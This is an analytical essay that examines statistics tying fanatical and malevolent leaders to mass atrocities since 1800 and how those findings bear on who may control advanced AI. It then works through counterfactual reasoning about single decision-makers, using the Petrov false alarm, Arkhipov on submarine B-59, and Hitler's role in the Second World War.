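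Althaus and Baumann's list of dictators who clearly had malevolent traits includes some who fall outside the top left cell. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania and Duvalier of Haiti were both brutal, but neither killed anything like 100,000 people.

A few invented numbers show why the missing cells matter. Suppose that 400 autocrats have ruled since 1800, that ten of them committed enormous atrocities, and that eight of those ten had malevolent traits. This looks like strong evidence against the traits, but it is compatible with two very different situations:

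| Autocrats with the traits | Rate of atrocity among them | Rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 400 | 8 of 40, or 20% | 2 of 360, or 0.6% |
| 320 of 400 | 8 of 320, or 2.5% | 2 of 80, or 2.5% |

If only 40 autocrats had the traits, keeping such people out of power would be extremely valuable. If 320 had them, the traits would make no difference to the risk. Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people may be overrepresented among political leaders, partly because they want power more than others do. This is a good reason to worry about who gains power, but it also suggests that the true count is closer to the second row. The more common the traits are among rulers, the less they can explain why a few rulers were so much worse than the rest.

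Economists have measured how much leaders matter, without judging their personalities, by studying what happens when a leader dies suddenly. This method doesn't separate the effect of cruel leaders from that of leaders in general.

### Fanaticism and 266 million deaths

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) defines a fanatic by three characteristics: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The most dangerous fanatics have all three. Martin Luther King had strong convictions but was not a fanatic in this sense, because he remained open to evidence and rejected violence.

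Fanaticism and malevolence often occur together, but they are different. Many fanatics will die for their cause, whereas malevolent people are usually selfish. Althaus and his co-authors think the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had malevolent traits, but the followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

This time they collected data and found 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in all. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68%. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the regimes of Stalin and Mao and the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China whose leader believed he was a messiah. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between states and the deaths in the Congo under King Leopold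 II of Belgium mainly to greed.

They also divided the deaths by type of regime and by motive:

| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | Not given | Under 3% |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

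These percentages imply a total of about 253 million deaths instead of 266 million, because this part of the analysis covers only events that killed more than 500,000 people. Smaller events account for the other 13 million. Even if none of them involved fanaticism, fanaticism's share would fall only to 65%. The figures for motive also leave 39 million deaths in neither group, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear.

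Of the 174 million deaths in the table that involved fanatical actors, 138 million occurred under totalitarian regimes, so fanaticism is a weaker explanation on its own than the table suggests. The overlap is unsurprising, because totalitarian regimes by definition impose an ideology on the whole of life. Outside those regimes, fanatical actors account for 36 million of the 100 million deaths, or just over a third. Fanaticism might therefore be a cause of totalitarian rule, or it might be especially deadly only when a totalitarian state puts it into practice.

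Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanaticism comes before power. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. These writings are better evidence than most of what we know about dictators' personalities, because a publication date does not depend on what the writer did later. But they are evidence only about fanatics who succeeded. A full comparison would also include the many people who published violent manifestos and never gained power.

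They make a similar mistake about war. They calculate that more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them, and they cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol in support of the idea that such conflicts cause revolutions. But this figure doesn't show how often wars lead to revolution. Geddes, who had used Skocpol's theory as one of her examples, found several Latin American countries that had lost wars without having a revolution afterwards.

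### Which deaths count as atrocities

Althaus and his co-authors count only intentional mass killing. They include the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They leave out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and China's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because they think the governments did not mean to starve people. They argue that intentional killings are better evidence of what the killers wanted for its own sake, and therefore of what similar people would do with more power.

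They could not apply the rule evenly. Nineteenth-century records rarely separate killings from deaths by hunger and disease, so their counts for the Congo, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt (a Muslim uprising in north-western China) include both. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese wars.

One reader thought it was circular to select intentional killings and then discover that fanatics had committed most of them. A co-author answered that people also kill intentionally for land, money or power, and that two of the ten worst cases are of this kind. The answer is correct, and the famines turn out to matter less than one might suspect:

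| Change to the published data | Fanatical share of deaths |
|---|---|
| No change | 69% |
| Add 30 million deaths in British India as non-fanatical | 61% |
| Add 30 million deaths in the Great Leap Forward as fanatical | 72% |
| Add both | 65% |

In 2020 Althaus and Baumann named the Great Leap Forward among the atrocities that linked malevolent leaders to enormous harm. But in 2026 Althaus and his co-authors attributed its deaths to delusional theories about farming, which creates a difficulty for the earlier study. If they are right, the deadliest episode of Mao's rule is evidence of how dangerous it is to obey a dogmatic ruler whom nobody dares to correct, but not good evidence about his sadism.

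Fanaticism is harder to classify than intent. Althaus and his co-authors say they are not historians and are uncertain about many of their classifications. They count fanaticism as a major driver if it was among the handful of most important causes, which is a low bar because large atrocities have several important causes. They also say that competition for power was present in essentially all atrocities. If it was important in each case, it would score ten out of ten by the same standard.

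Eswaran (2021) combines the two explanations in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*. His model assumes that groups commit atrocities to gain territory, and that a division into "us" and "them" makes them more willing to do so. Using data for 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion is a stronger factor than ethnicity.

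Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) comes closer to the comparison that Geddes asks for. It examines 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Mass murder was about two and a half times as likely where the ruling elite held an ideology that excluded a whole category of people, and about three and a half times as likely under an autocratic government. The study supports the view that ideology matters, even when cases without mass murder are included. It also makes ideology look like one risk factor among several, a more modest conclusion than the figure of 69% suggests.

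### How much depends on a few events

The deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events make up most of the total. Adding one more world war to a list of a hundred conflicts could double the average number of deaths per conflict. In the data that Althaus and his co-authors collected, the ten worst events killed an average of about 18 million people each, while the other 106 killed an average of about 800,000.

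Althaus and his co-authors think their table of the ten worst atrocities is more informative because it covers most of the deaths. That helps describe who died and why, but it is a weakness for predicting the next atrocity, because the 174 million deaths come from a small number of events. The Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin and Mao almost certainly killed over 100 million people between them, according to Althaus and his co-authors. If we attribute all those deaths to fanatics and remove them, fanatics account for at most 48% of the remaining deaths, so the claim that fanatics caused most deaths from mass violence depends on these four events.

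Those four were not fully independent either. The Soviet Union helped found and train the Chinese Communist Party, and fear of communism helped Hitler win support. A historian could reasonably describe three of the four as parts of one long crisis that began in 1914.

The count of eight in ten also depends on how events are grouped. Althaus and his co-authors list the Second World War as three atrocities. If it were a single entry, six of the original fanatical cases would remain and two smaller events would move into the top ten, so the count could be anywhere from six to eight. Adjusting for world population would bring in the Napoleonic Wars, which they regard as mainly non-fanatical, and reduce the count to seven. The share of deaths is a better summary than the count because regrouping events doesn't change it.

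The computer scientist Aaron Clauset has shown that a few extreme events are weak evidence of a trend. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the larger wars fit a power law, with the number of wars causing more than *x* deaths proportional to *x* to the power of −0.53. Raising *x* tenfold therefore reduces the number of wars by a factor of only about 3.4 (10 to the power of 0.53). Under such a power law, the average death toll never stabilizes as more wars are added, because eventually one is large enough to change it.

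Clauset then asked whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely. His model often produced quiet periods of that length by chance. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change. The risk may well have fallen, for example because of nuclear weapons or trade, but we cannot yet confirm this from the record of wars.

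If atrocities are distributed in roughly the same way, we should be equally careful about drawing conclusions from their recent history. The last of the ten worst ended in the 1970s, but fifty years without another on the scale of Stalin's or Mao's is not reassuring. Althaus and his co-authors also calculate that the three states they consider clearly fanatical, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, have only about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, which is somewhat reassuring.

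### Indonesia and the Mongols

An Indonesian sociologist objected that an ideology can be dangerous without looking like fanaticism. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists. Western governments that saw themselves as defenders of freedom encouraged the purge and supplied intelligence. A co-author of the study called the massacres horrible and agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but he attributed the killing to a fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles.

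Other readers pointed out that communists make the same excuse when they say that Stalin betrayed communism. The co-author replied that the cases differ because the CIA had to hide its operations from Congress and the public, while Lenin planned to concentrate all power in one party. This is a fair distinction between the doctrines, but it doesn't help the victims of a government that follows its principles only at home. If the dataset lists deaths under the regime that did the killing, the figure of under 3% for democracies also leaves out massacres that democracies encouraged elsewhere.

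Another reader argued that the Mongols simply wanted an empire and did not consider their enemies evil. Abolishing fanaticism, he said, would stop the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The co-author answered that Genghis Khan came to believe the supreme god had chosen him to rule, and treated anyone who denied his right to world power as an enemy. The reader thought this argument was weak because the early Mongol Empire was so religiously tolerant.

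The data start in 1800, six centuries after the Mongol conquests began, and nobody knows how many people those conquests killed. TRT World's *The rise of organised violence in the modern world* warns that pre-modern writers routinely exaggerated. The historian Josephus reported over a million deaths in the Roman siege of Jerusalem, a city that archaeologists think had fewer than 60,000 inhabitants. Still, the starting date matters. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800, and the slave traders' main motive was profit. An earlier date would also add religious conflicts such as the Thirty Years' War, so it is hard to guess whether it would raise or lower the share of atrocities involving fanatical ideologies.

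The replies about Indonesia and the Mongols are both weakened by handling an apparent exception with a wider definition of fanaticism. Althaus and his co-authors also describe the two exceptions in their table as partly driven by forms of fanaticism, namely colonial racism in the Congo and fervent nationalism in 1914. If anti-communism, nationalism, racism and a belief in one's own destiny can all be fanatical, it is hard to imagine a large atrocity that would count against the theory.

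The reader who raised the Mongols proposed that imbalances of power cause atrocities, and that ideology usually accompanies them without causing them. The co-author replied that very unequal power can keep the peace, since the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant, was among the most peaceful in modern history. Clauset's results suggest that 25 years is far too short to establish this. The genocide in Rwanda also happened during those years, despite American dominance.

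### From past deaths to the people who may control AI

Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent person in charge of an AI project to take more risks, ignore warning signs and make threats more readily. They also fear that a cruel dictator with advanced AI might rule permanently. In the later study, Althaus and his co-authors add that making AI systems obedient will not help if the person they obey is a fanatic or a sadist.

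This warning requires only that people like Stalin exist and sometimes come to govern great powers, and history puts that beyond doubt. The statistics add nothing to it, because they measure the share of past deaths that fanatics were behind (69%), not the chance that whoever controls AI will be a fanatic. Althaus and his co-authors think that chance is fairly low at present, at least for the states they consider fanatical. They note that the leading AI companies are American, and consider it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up.

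Fanatics do not have to catch up technologically if they can take over a country that is already ahead. In Germany, which led the world in several sciences, the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Althaus et al. are therefore right to worry about AI-enabled coups in democracies as well as about Iran and North Korea. But the evidence for worrying about such coups comes from how fanatics have gained power rather than from how many people they later killed.

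Company executives and the governments of the United States and China are the most likely to control advanced AI in the near future. Critics usually accuse them of wanting profit or of racing against rivals. The same motives appear in the two exceptions in the table of the ten worst atrocities. Leopold ran the Congo as his private property and made a fortune from its rubber, and the governments of 1914 feared falling behind one another. These two cases are the precedents that most resemble today's AI industry, and anyone who used the table to argue that only fanatics are dangerous would overlook them.

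Althaus and his co-authors still argue for concentrating on fanatics. They expect hunger, disease and accidents to kill fewer people as technology improves, so the future will depend increasingly on what powerful people want. A greedy or ambitious ruler could get what he wants without making anyone suffer, and would probably accept a bargain, but a fanatic might want the suffering itself. *David Althaus's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, points out that many fanatical ideologies call for extreme punishment of wrongdoers, who may include everyone outside the faith.

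The argument is plausible, but intentional killings are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Many people who kill deliberately do so as a means to something else. Stalin had real and imagined rivals shot largely to protect his position, and we do not know what he would have done if AI had made him completely secure. The argument also assumes that unintended harm will fade. The Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million people because officials carried out a bad plan and hid the results from Mao, who had ordered it. A ruler whose AI systems obeyed and flattered him could cause a similar disaster without wanting anyone to die.

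Surveys provide more direct evidence about people's values. Althaus and his co-authors asked 1,084 people in six countries whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only those who agreed, chose "forever" as the right length of punishment in a separate question, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These people made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The result is disturbing, although condemning imaginary people in a questionnaire has no consequences, and few of the respondents are likely ever to control an AI system.

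The study also warns that AI systems might have fanatical values of their own. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". This shows that a language model can imitate a fanatic. The death tolls, like the Spanish conquests, are not evidence about whether a system could come to hold such values and act on them. The history of fanaticism is more useful for deciding what to test for, and Althaus and his co-authors propose testing AI models for fanatical traits before release.

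Testing people is harder. Althaus and Baumann want to screen leaders for malevolent traits, but they admit that an intelligent person can cheat on the existing questionnaires and interviews. Screening for fanaticism would require deciding which beliefs are fanatical, and a government could easily abuse that power. Even people who worry about AI may be at risk of fanaticism. A reader remarked that someone who believes the entire future is at stake could use that to justify almost anything, and a co-author agreed. Rules that stop any one person from using a powerful AI system without the consent of others would not require anyone to identify sadists and fanatics in advance, and would also apply to someone like Leopold.

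## How to test whether an outcome depended on one person

Keeping cruel or fanatical people out of power does little good if their replacements would do the same things. Warnings about dangerous leaders therefore depend on the claim that someone else would have acted differently, which nobody can observe. Philosophers have worked out what such claims mean, and historians and political scientists have proposed rules for judging them. These rules make it possible to identify many bad arguments, though the answers remain uncertain.

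### Depending, causing and being responsible

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard definition of counterfactual dependence in 1973. For two separate events *c* and *e* that both happened, *e* depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have happened had *c* not happened.

Lewis works out what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, *e* depends on *c* if some world with neither event is more similar to the real one than any world with *e* but not *c*. The most similar worlds without *c* usually match real history until just before *c*, then depart from it through one small change.

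Suppose an officer dismisses a warning of a missile attack, and we ask what would have happened if he had believed it. On Lewis's account, we hold the past fixed, so the evidence stays as it was and only the officer's response changes. This rules out the common mistake of reasoning backward that he would have believed the warning only if the evidence had been better, so there would probably have been a real attack.

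An action can cause an outcome that does not depend on it. Two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator, and both take aim. The first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. If she had not fired, the second would have shot the dictator instead, so the death did not depend on her, but she still caused it. The second assassin was a backup cause, something that would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had been absent.

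Lewis dealt with this case by looking at the intermediate steps. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already decided not to fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's taking aim. For Lewis, one event causes another if a chain of such dependences connects them, and no chain connects the second assassin to the death. Cases such as two bullets striking at the same instant are harder. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual theories get some standard cases wrong.

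Whether a person is responsible for an outcome is a separate question from whether it depended on them. An assassin who kills a dictator is responsible for the death even if a second assassin would otherwise have killed him. An outcome can also depend on someone who is not responsible for it. In Sarajevo in June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car stopped in front of his assassin, Gavrilo Princip, because the procession had taken a wrong turn. If the First World War depended on the assassination, it probably depended on the wrong turn too, but nobody blames the driver for the war. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, notes that scholars judge a leader's responsibility by asking whether he could reasonably have acted differently, which means looking at the choices he had and their likely consequences.

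An outcome can depend on an event that does little to explain it. Levy gives the example of a player who drops a pass near the end of a football game. Catching it would have won the game, but many earlier plays also help to explain the defeat. Similarly, a historian explaining the outbreak of war in 1914 would say much more about alliances and war plans than about the archduke's driver.

| | First assassin | Driver in Sarajevo |
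|---|---|---|
| Did the outcome depend on this person's action? | No, because the second assassin would have fired | Yes, if nothing else would have started the war |
| Did the action help to cause the outcome? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the person responsible for the outcome? | Yes | No |
| How much does the action explain? | How the dictator died, but not why he was bound to | Very little |

### Rules for judging what-if claims

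The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published a set of rules for historical what-ifs in 1996. Lebow kept several of them and added his own in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), and Levy later drew up a similar list.

The first step is to specify both the hypothetical change and the outcome. "If the assassination in Sarajevo had failed" could mean that Princip missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody attacked the couple. As Levy points out, Austria-Hungary might have responded differently in each case. "There would have been no war" is just as vague, since it could mean no local war with Serbia or no world war, either in the summer of 1914 or over the next several years.

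The more broadly we describe an outcome, the more likely it is that other causes would have produced it even without a particular person. One gunman could decide whether Archduke Franz Ferdinand died on 28 June 1914, but not whether Europe had a major war at some point in the century. In *Unmaking the West*, Tetlock, Lebow and Parker (2006) asked historians whether small changes could have prevented the West's rise to world dominance. They point out that removing the British Empire would not be enough, because another Western power might have taken its place.

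The imagined change should also be as small as possible, a rule called the minimal rewrite, because, as the sociologist Max Weber argued, the more we alter people's goals and circumstances, the less we can predict what they will do. It is easy to imagine the archduke surviving, since a bomb had already missed him that morning and Princip got his chance only through the wrong turn. It is much harder to say whether the Cold War would have happened if the Soviet Union had been a democracy, because whatever made it democratic by 1945 would have changed many other things too.

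Claims about leaders often fit this rule well, because an illness, an assassination or a close election can replace one person without changing the rest of the country. A few hundred more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president of the United States in 2000. But a small change doesn't always lead to a different outcome. Levy cites the political scientist Frank Harvey, who concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq, as George W. Bush did.

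The change must also be compatible with everything else the argument assumes. The economist Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too. Lebow's political example is the argument that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, since he was more hawkish than Kennedy. But a more hawkish president might also have sent American forces to support the failing invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. If those forces had overthrown Fidel Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

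Tetlock and Belkin also wanted what-if claims to be consistent with well-established theories and statistics. Lebow thinks this standard is too strict, because historians and political scientists agree on few theories. He asks only that they state the theories and findings they rely on. This seems right, but it makes the rule much weaker, since two scholars can follow it and still reach opposite conclusions.

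Probability limits counterfactual arguments more strictly, because each added step makes the predicted outcome less likely. Lebow imagines someone arguing that neither world war nor the Holocaust would have happened if Mozart had lived to 65. In this argument, Mozart invents a new style, other artists copy it, Romanticism declines, and nationalism is milder as a result. Even if each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, a chain of five steps would have only about a 3% chance of being completed, and a chain of eight about 0.4%. The twentieth century might still have been very different if Mozart had lived, but nobody can say how. It is therefore much easier to argue that events would have gone differently than to say what would have happened instead.

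Finally, later events may return history to its original course. Lebow calls these second-order counterfactuals. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that Spain came close to landing an army in England in 1588 and would almost certainly have conquered the country if it had. But they expect that England would soon have freed itself under Philip II's less capable successor. The conquest of Mexico may be another example. The historian Ross Hassig reasons that if the Aztecs had defeated Cortés, Spain might well have tried again, and by then disease could have weakened the empire enough for the second attempt to succeed. In that case, the Aztec Empire would have fallen even without Cortés's victory, though later and in a different way.

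To test whether the end of the Cold War depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, Lebow would study the men who might have led the Soviet Union instead, such as Viktor Grishin, Grigory Romanov and Yegor Ligachev. Historians can infer what each man would have tried to do from his career and past positions, and what he could have done from the Soviet Union's situation in 1985. This is ordinary historical research, but many people who call a leader indispensable have not done it.

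### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. They soon reported four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that an American attack would begin with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Ground radars detected nothing in the following minutes, and investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

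Petrov has become famous as the man who saved the world. To test this claim, we first have to choose what to change about that night. We could imagine that Petrov reported an attack. The outcome then depends only on how his superiors and the Soviet leadership would have responded. Or we could imagine that another officer was on duty, which is a very small change, since by some accounts Petrov was only filling in for a colleague. But then we also have to ask what the other officer would have done. He might also have called the alarm false, in which case the outcome didn't depend on Petrov being on duty.

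If another officer had been on duty, the chance of a nuclear war would have been:

chance of war = (chance that he reports an attack) × (chance that the leaders launch, given his report)

Petrov said that his colleagues had purely military training, unlike him, and would have reported an attack. He knew them, but he was guessing about how they would have behaved under pressure. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study:

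| Chance that leaders launch after a report | Chance of war if the other officer had an 80% chance of reporting an attack | Chance of war if he had a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

Halving our estimate for the other officer only halves the chance of war. But our estimate for the leaders could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, which changes the chance of war by a factor of 500. Whether Petrov saved the world therefore depends mostly on how the leaders would have responded.

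Some evidence supports choosing a high figure for the leaders. They would have had only minutes to decide, and relations with the United States were terrible. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill and feared an American surprise attack. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the incident was the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war.

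Other evidence supports a low figure. The ground radars would still have detected no missiles, whatever Petrov said. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, also doubts that the alarm would have led to a launch.

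Three other false alarms spread further than Petrov's without causing a war. In 1979 a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a similar alarm. In 1995 Russian officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin to what turned out to be a Norwegian research rocket. This record is only mildly reassuring, because even if each alarm had had a 50% chance of leading to a launch, all three would have ended harmlessly one time in eight. All three also happened at less tense moments than September 1983.

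Under Lewis's second definition, for cases that involve chance, *e* depends on *c* if *e* would have been much less likely without *c*. Once Petrov had called the alarm false, peace that night was almost certain. If a substitute would have brought a 40% chance of war, peace was only 60% likely without Petrov, so it depended on him. If the chance of war was 0.8%, peace was 99.2% likely without him and did not depend on him in this sense. The lower figures fit the evidence better, because the leaders would have had to launch while their radars showed nothing. It is therefore probably wrong to say that there would have been a nuclear war without Petrov.

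Even so, few people ever make a decision as important as Petrov's. If a nuclear war would have killed 200 million people, a 0.8% chance of one amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths. Petrov also deserves credit for good judgement even if his superiors would have stopped the mistake, because he could not have known that they would.

### Vasili Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. It had been out of contact with Moscow for days, and the crew were suffering from heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. The crew did not fire it, and many people credit Vasili Arkhipov,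 the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be on board.

Far fewer safeguards protected the world from Savitsky than from a mistaken report by Petrov. Senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide to launch if Petrov had reported an attack, whereas nobody outside the submarine could have stopped Savitsky if he had decided to fire. Arkhipov could also easily have been absent, since the brigade had sent four submarines and he could have sailed on any of them.

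But we know much less about what Arkhipov did. Orlov said that Savitsky controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting both Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Orlov did not describe the vote in the popular version, in which three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire and Arkhipov alone refused. In a talk in 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came later, after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft were flying low over it and firing. Soviet submariners have also disagreed about how close Savitsky came to using the torpedo and what permission he needed. Savitsky might have calmed down by himself, or Maslennikov might have persuaded him, and either could have prevented the launch without Arkhipov.

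It is also uncertain what would have happened if the torpedo had exploded. American commanders would have been responding to sunken ships and dead sailors, not to a doubtful signal on a screen. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, considers a similar disaster in which the United States invades Cuba. Soviet troops might have destroyed the invasion fleet with short-range nuclear missiles that the Kennedy administration did not know were there, and the United States might then have launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Even then, Lebow allows that escalation could have stopped short of all-out nuclear war.

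Arkhipov has a better claim than Petrov to have prevented a nuclear war if the popular version is true, but hardly any claim if Savitsky would have surfaced anyway. Historians still have to establish what Arkhipov did, whereas they know fairly well what Petrov did and argue about what would have followed had he acted differently.

### How detail changes experts' judgments

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) ran experiments on specialists in world politics to see whether imagining alternatives could reduce this bias. One of their cases was the Cuban missile crisis.

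One experiment divided the experts into three groups. The first group judged how inevitable the outcome of the crisis had been. The second answered the same questions after reading about three moments at which events might have gone differently. The third group also read three arguments for why each alternative was plausible. The more the experts had read about the alternatives, the less inevitable they thought the actual outcome had been.

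The experts' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Lebow reports that, in the same questionnaire, they estimated both when some kind of peaceful ending had become inevitable and when every more violent ending had become impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but when the experts answered the second, they thought the outcome had stayed open for longer.

Tetlock and Lebow also divided the violent endings into six kinds, based on whether fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and whether it killed fewer than 100 people, more than 100 with conventional weapons, or more than 100 with nuclear weapons. When the experts judged each kind separately, their probabilities added up to more than they had given to violent endings as a whole.

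As an invented example, suppose an expert thinks a peaceful ending was 70% likely on a certain day of the crisis, which leaves 30% for all the violent endings together. When she is asked about the six violent endings one at a time, she finds each conceivable and gives it 10%. Her estimates add up to 130%, so at least one must be wrong. The experiment cannot show which, because nobody knows how likely war really was.

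In the experiments, experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked firm explanations were more likely to deny that history had nearly gone another way. Imagining alternatives in detail made experts more open to that possibility, but Tetlock and Lebow warn that it can also lead to the opposite error of giving too much probability to too many scenarios.

The Petrov and Arkhipov incidents are particularly easy to imagine, and details such as the bunker, the alarm and the stifling submarine make nuclear war seem more likely. But these details provide little evidence about what Andropov or Kennedy would have done. Estimating the chance of peace as well as the chance of each kind of war, then checking that the figures add up to 100%, can help keep vivid details from inflating the estimates.

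### Carr's and Evans's objections

In *What Is History?* (1961), the British historian E. H. Carr dismissed historical what-ifs as parlour games. According to Levy, critics usually complain that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate freely about what would have followed, and reach conclusions that suit their own politics. Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, emphasized the last complaint in *Altered Pasts* (2013), where he found wishful thinking throughout the genre.

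Their complaints apply to some well-known examples. The historian Niall Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, Europe might have become something like today's European Union. Lebow defends what-if reasoning but calls this suggestion outlandish. Germany would have had to defeat France and Russia, persuade its neighbours to accept its leadership, give up any further conquests, and become liberal and peaceful. Ferguson gives no argument connecting these steps.

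The main reply to Carr and Evans is that historians cannot avoid counterfactual reasoning. Lebow argues that when we say one event caused another, we assume that the second would not have happened without the first, other things being equal. Carr himself wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him.

Lebow's reply is slightly too strong because some causes have backups. The first assassin caused a death that would have happened without her. Similarly, a historian can say that a ruler caused a massacre without claiming that his rivals would have prevented one. But the historian still has to assume that this massacre would not have happened as it did without the ruler's orders. Levy more carefully says that nearly all causal statements imply some kind of counterfactual. Anyone who says that a ruler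 made the decisive difference, or none, has to compare what happened with what would have happened without him.

What-if arguments can support the view that a different leader or decision would have made little difference, even though most people who write them emphasise chance and individual choices. That emphasis is partly why Carr, who believed that large social forces drive history, was hostile to them. Harvey, for example, concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too, and the historian Paul Schroeder argued that avoiding the First World War would have taken too many changes, all of them too difficult. Levy criticises Evans for defining counterfactuals as changes that lead to different outcomes, a definition that leaves out both arguments.

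The charge of bias is harder to answer. Lebow thinks Europe would have had at least an even chance of staying at peace for the next decade if the archduke had survived, while Schroeder thinks war was practically unavoidable. They have studied the same events, and no rule can settle their disagreement. Such rules work best when the change and the outcome are close together, as they were for Petrov, because there are fewer steps at which a writer's preferences can affect the answer. Carr's and Evans's warnings apply most strongly to claims that span decades, including most accounts of the twentieth century without Hitler.

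## Whether the Second World War and the Holocaust depended on Hitler

Several leading historians believe that neither the Second World War nor the Holocaust would have happened without Hitler, even though many thousands of people helped to bring them about. His political career lasted 26 years, whereas Petrov's decision might have caused a launch within minutes.

### Mueller's argument about the war

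In *A Determined Man*, the political scientist John Mueller (2018) argues that without Hitler, Europe would probably have had no continental war after 1918. Before 1914 many European writers and politicians praised war as noble and cleansing, but after 1918 hardly anyone did. Another great war therefore required a government that wanted land other powers would defend, was willing to fight for it, and could lead a reluctant country into war. Mueller thinks no German leader except Hitler would have met these conditions.

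The other leading Nazis had different aims. Hermann Göring, the regime's second-in-command, hoped to dominate central Europe indirectly and acquire colonies overseas. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union against Britain. The generals had pushed for war in 1914, but in 1938 and 1939 they feared a repeat of the First World War and stalled.

Mueller also doubts that anyone else could have won the country over. Confidential reports by police and party officials described a population that dreaded war. In September 1938 the American journalist William Shirer watched a motorised division drive through Berlin toward the Czech frontier. People ducked into the subway instead of cheering the troops as crowds had in 1914, and so few came to watch that Hitler gave up reviewing the soldiers.

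Finally, Hitler took risks that others would have avoided. Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw told Laurence Rees, in *Hitler and the origins of the war*, that Göring asked Hitler in August 1939 whether they always had to go for broke. Hitler replied that he had done so all his life.

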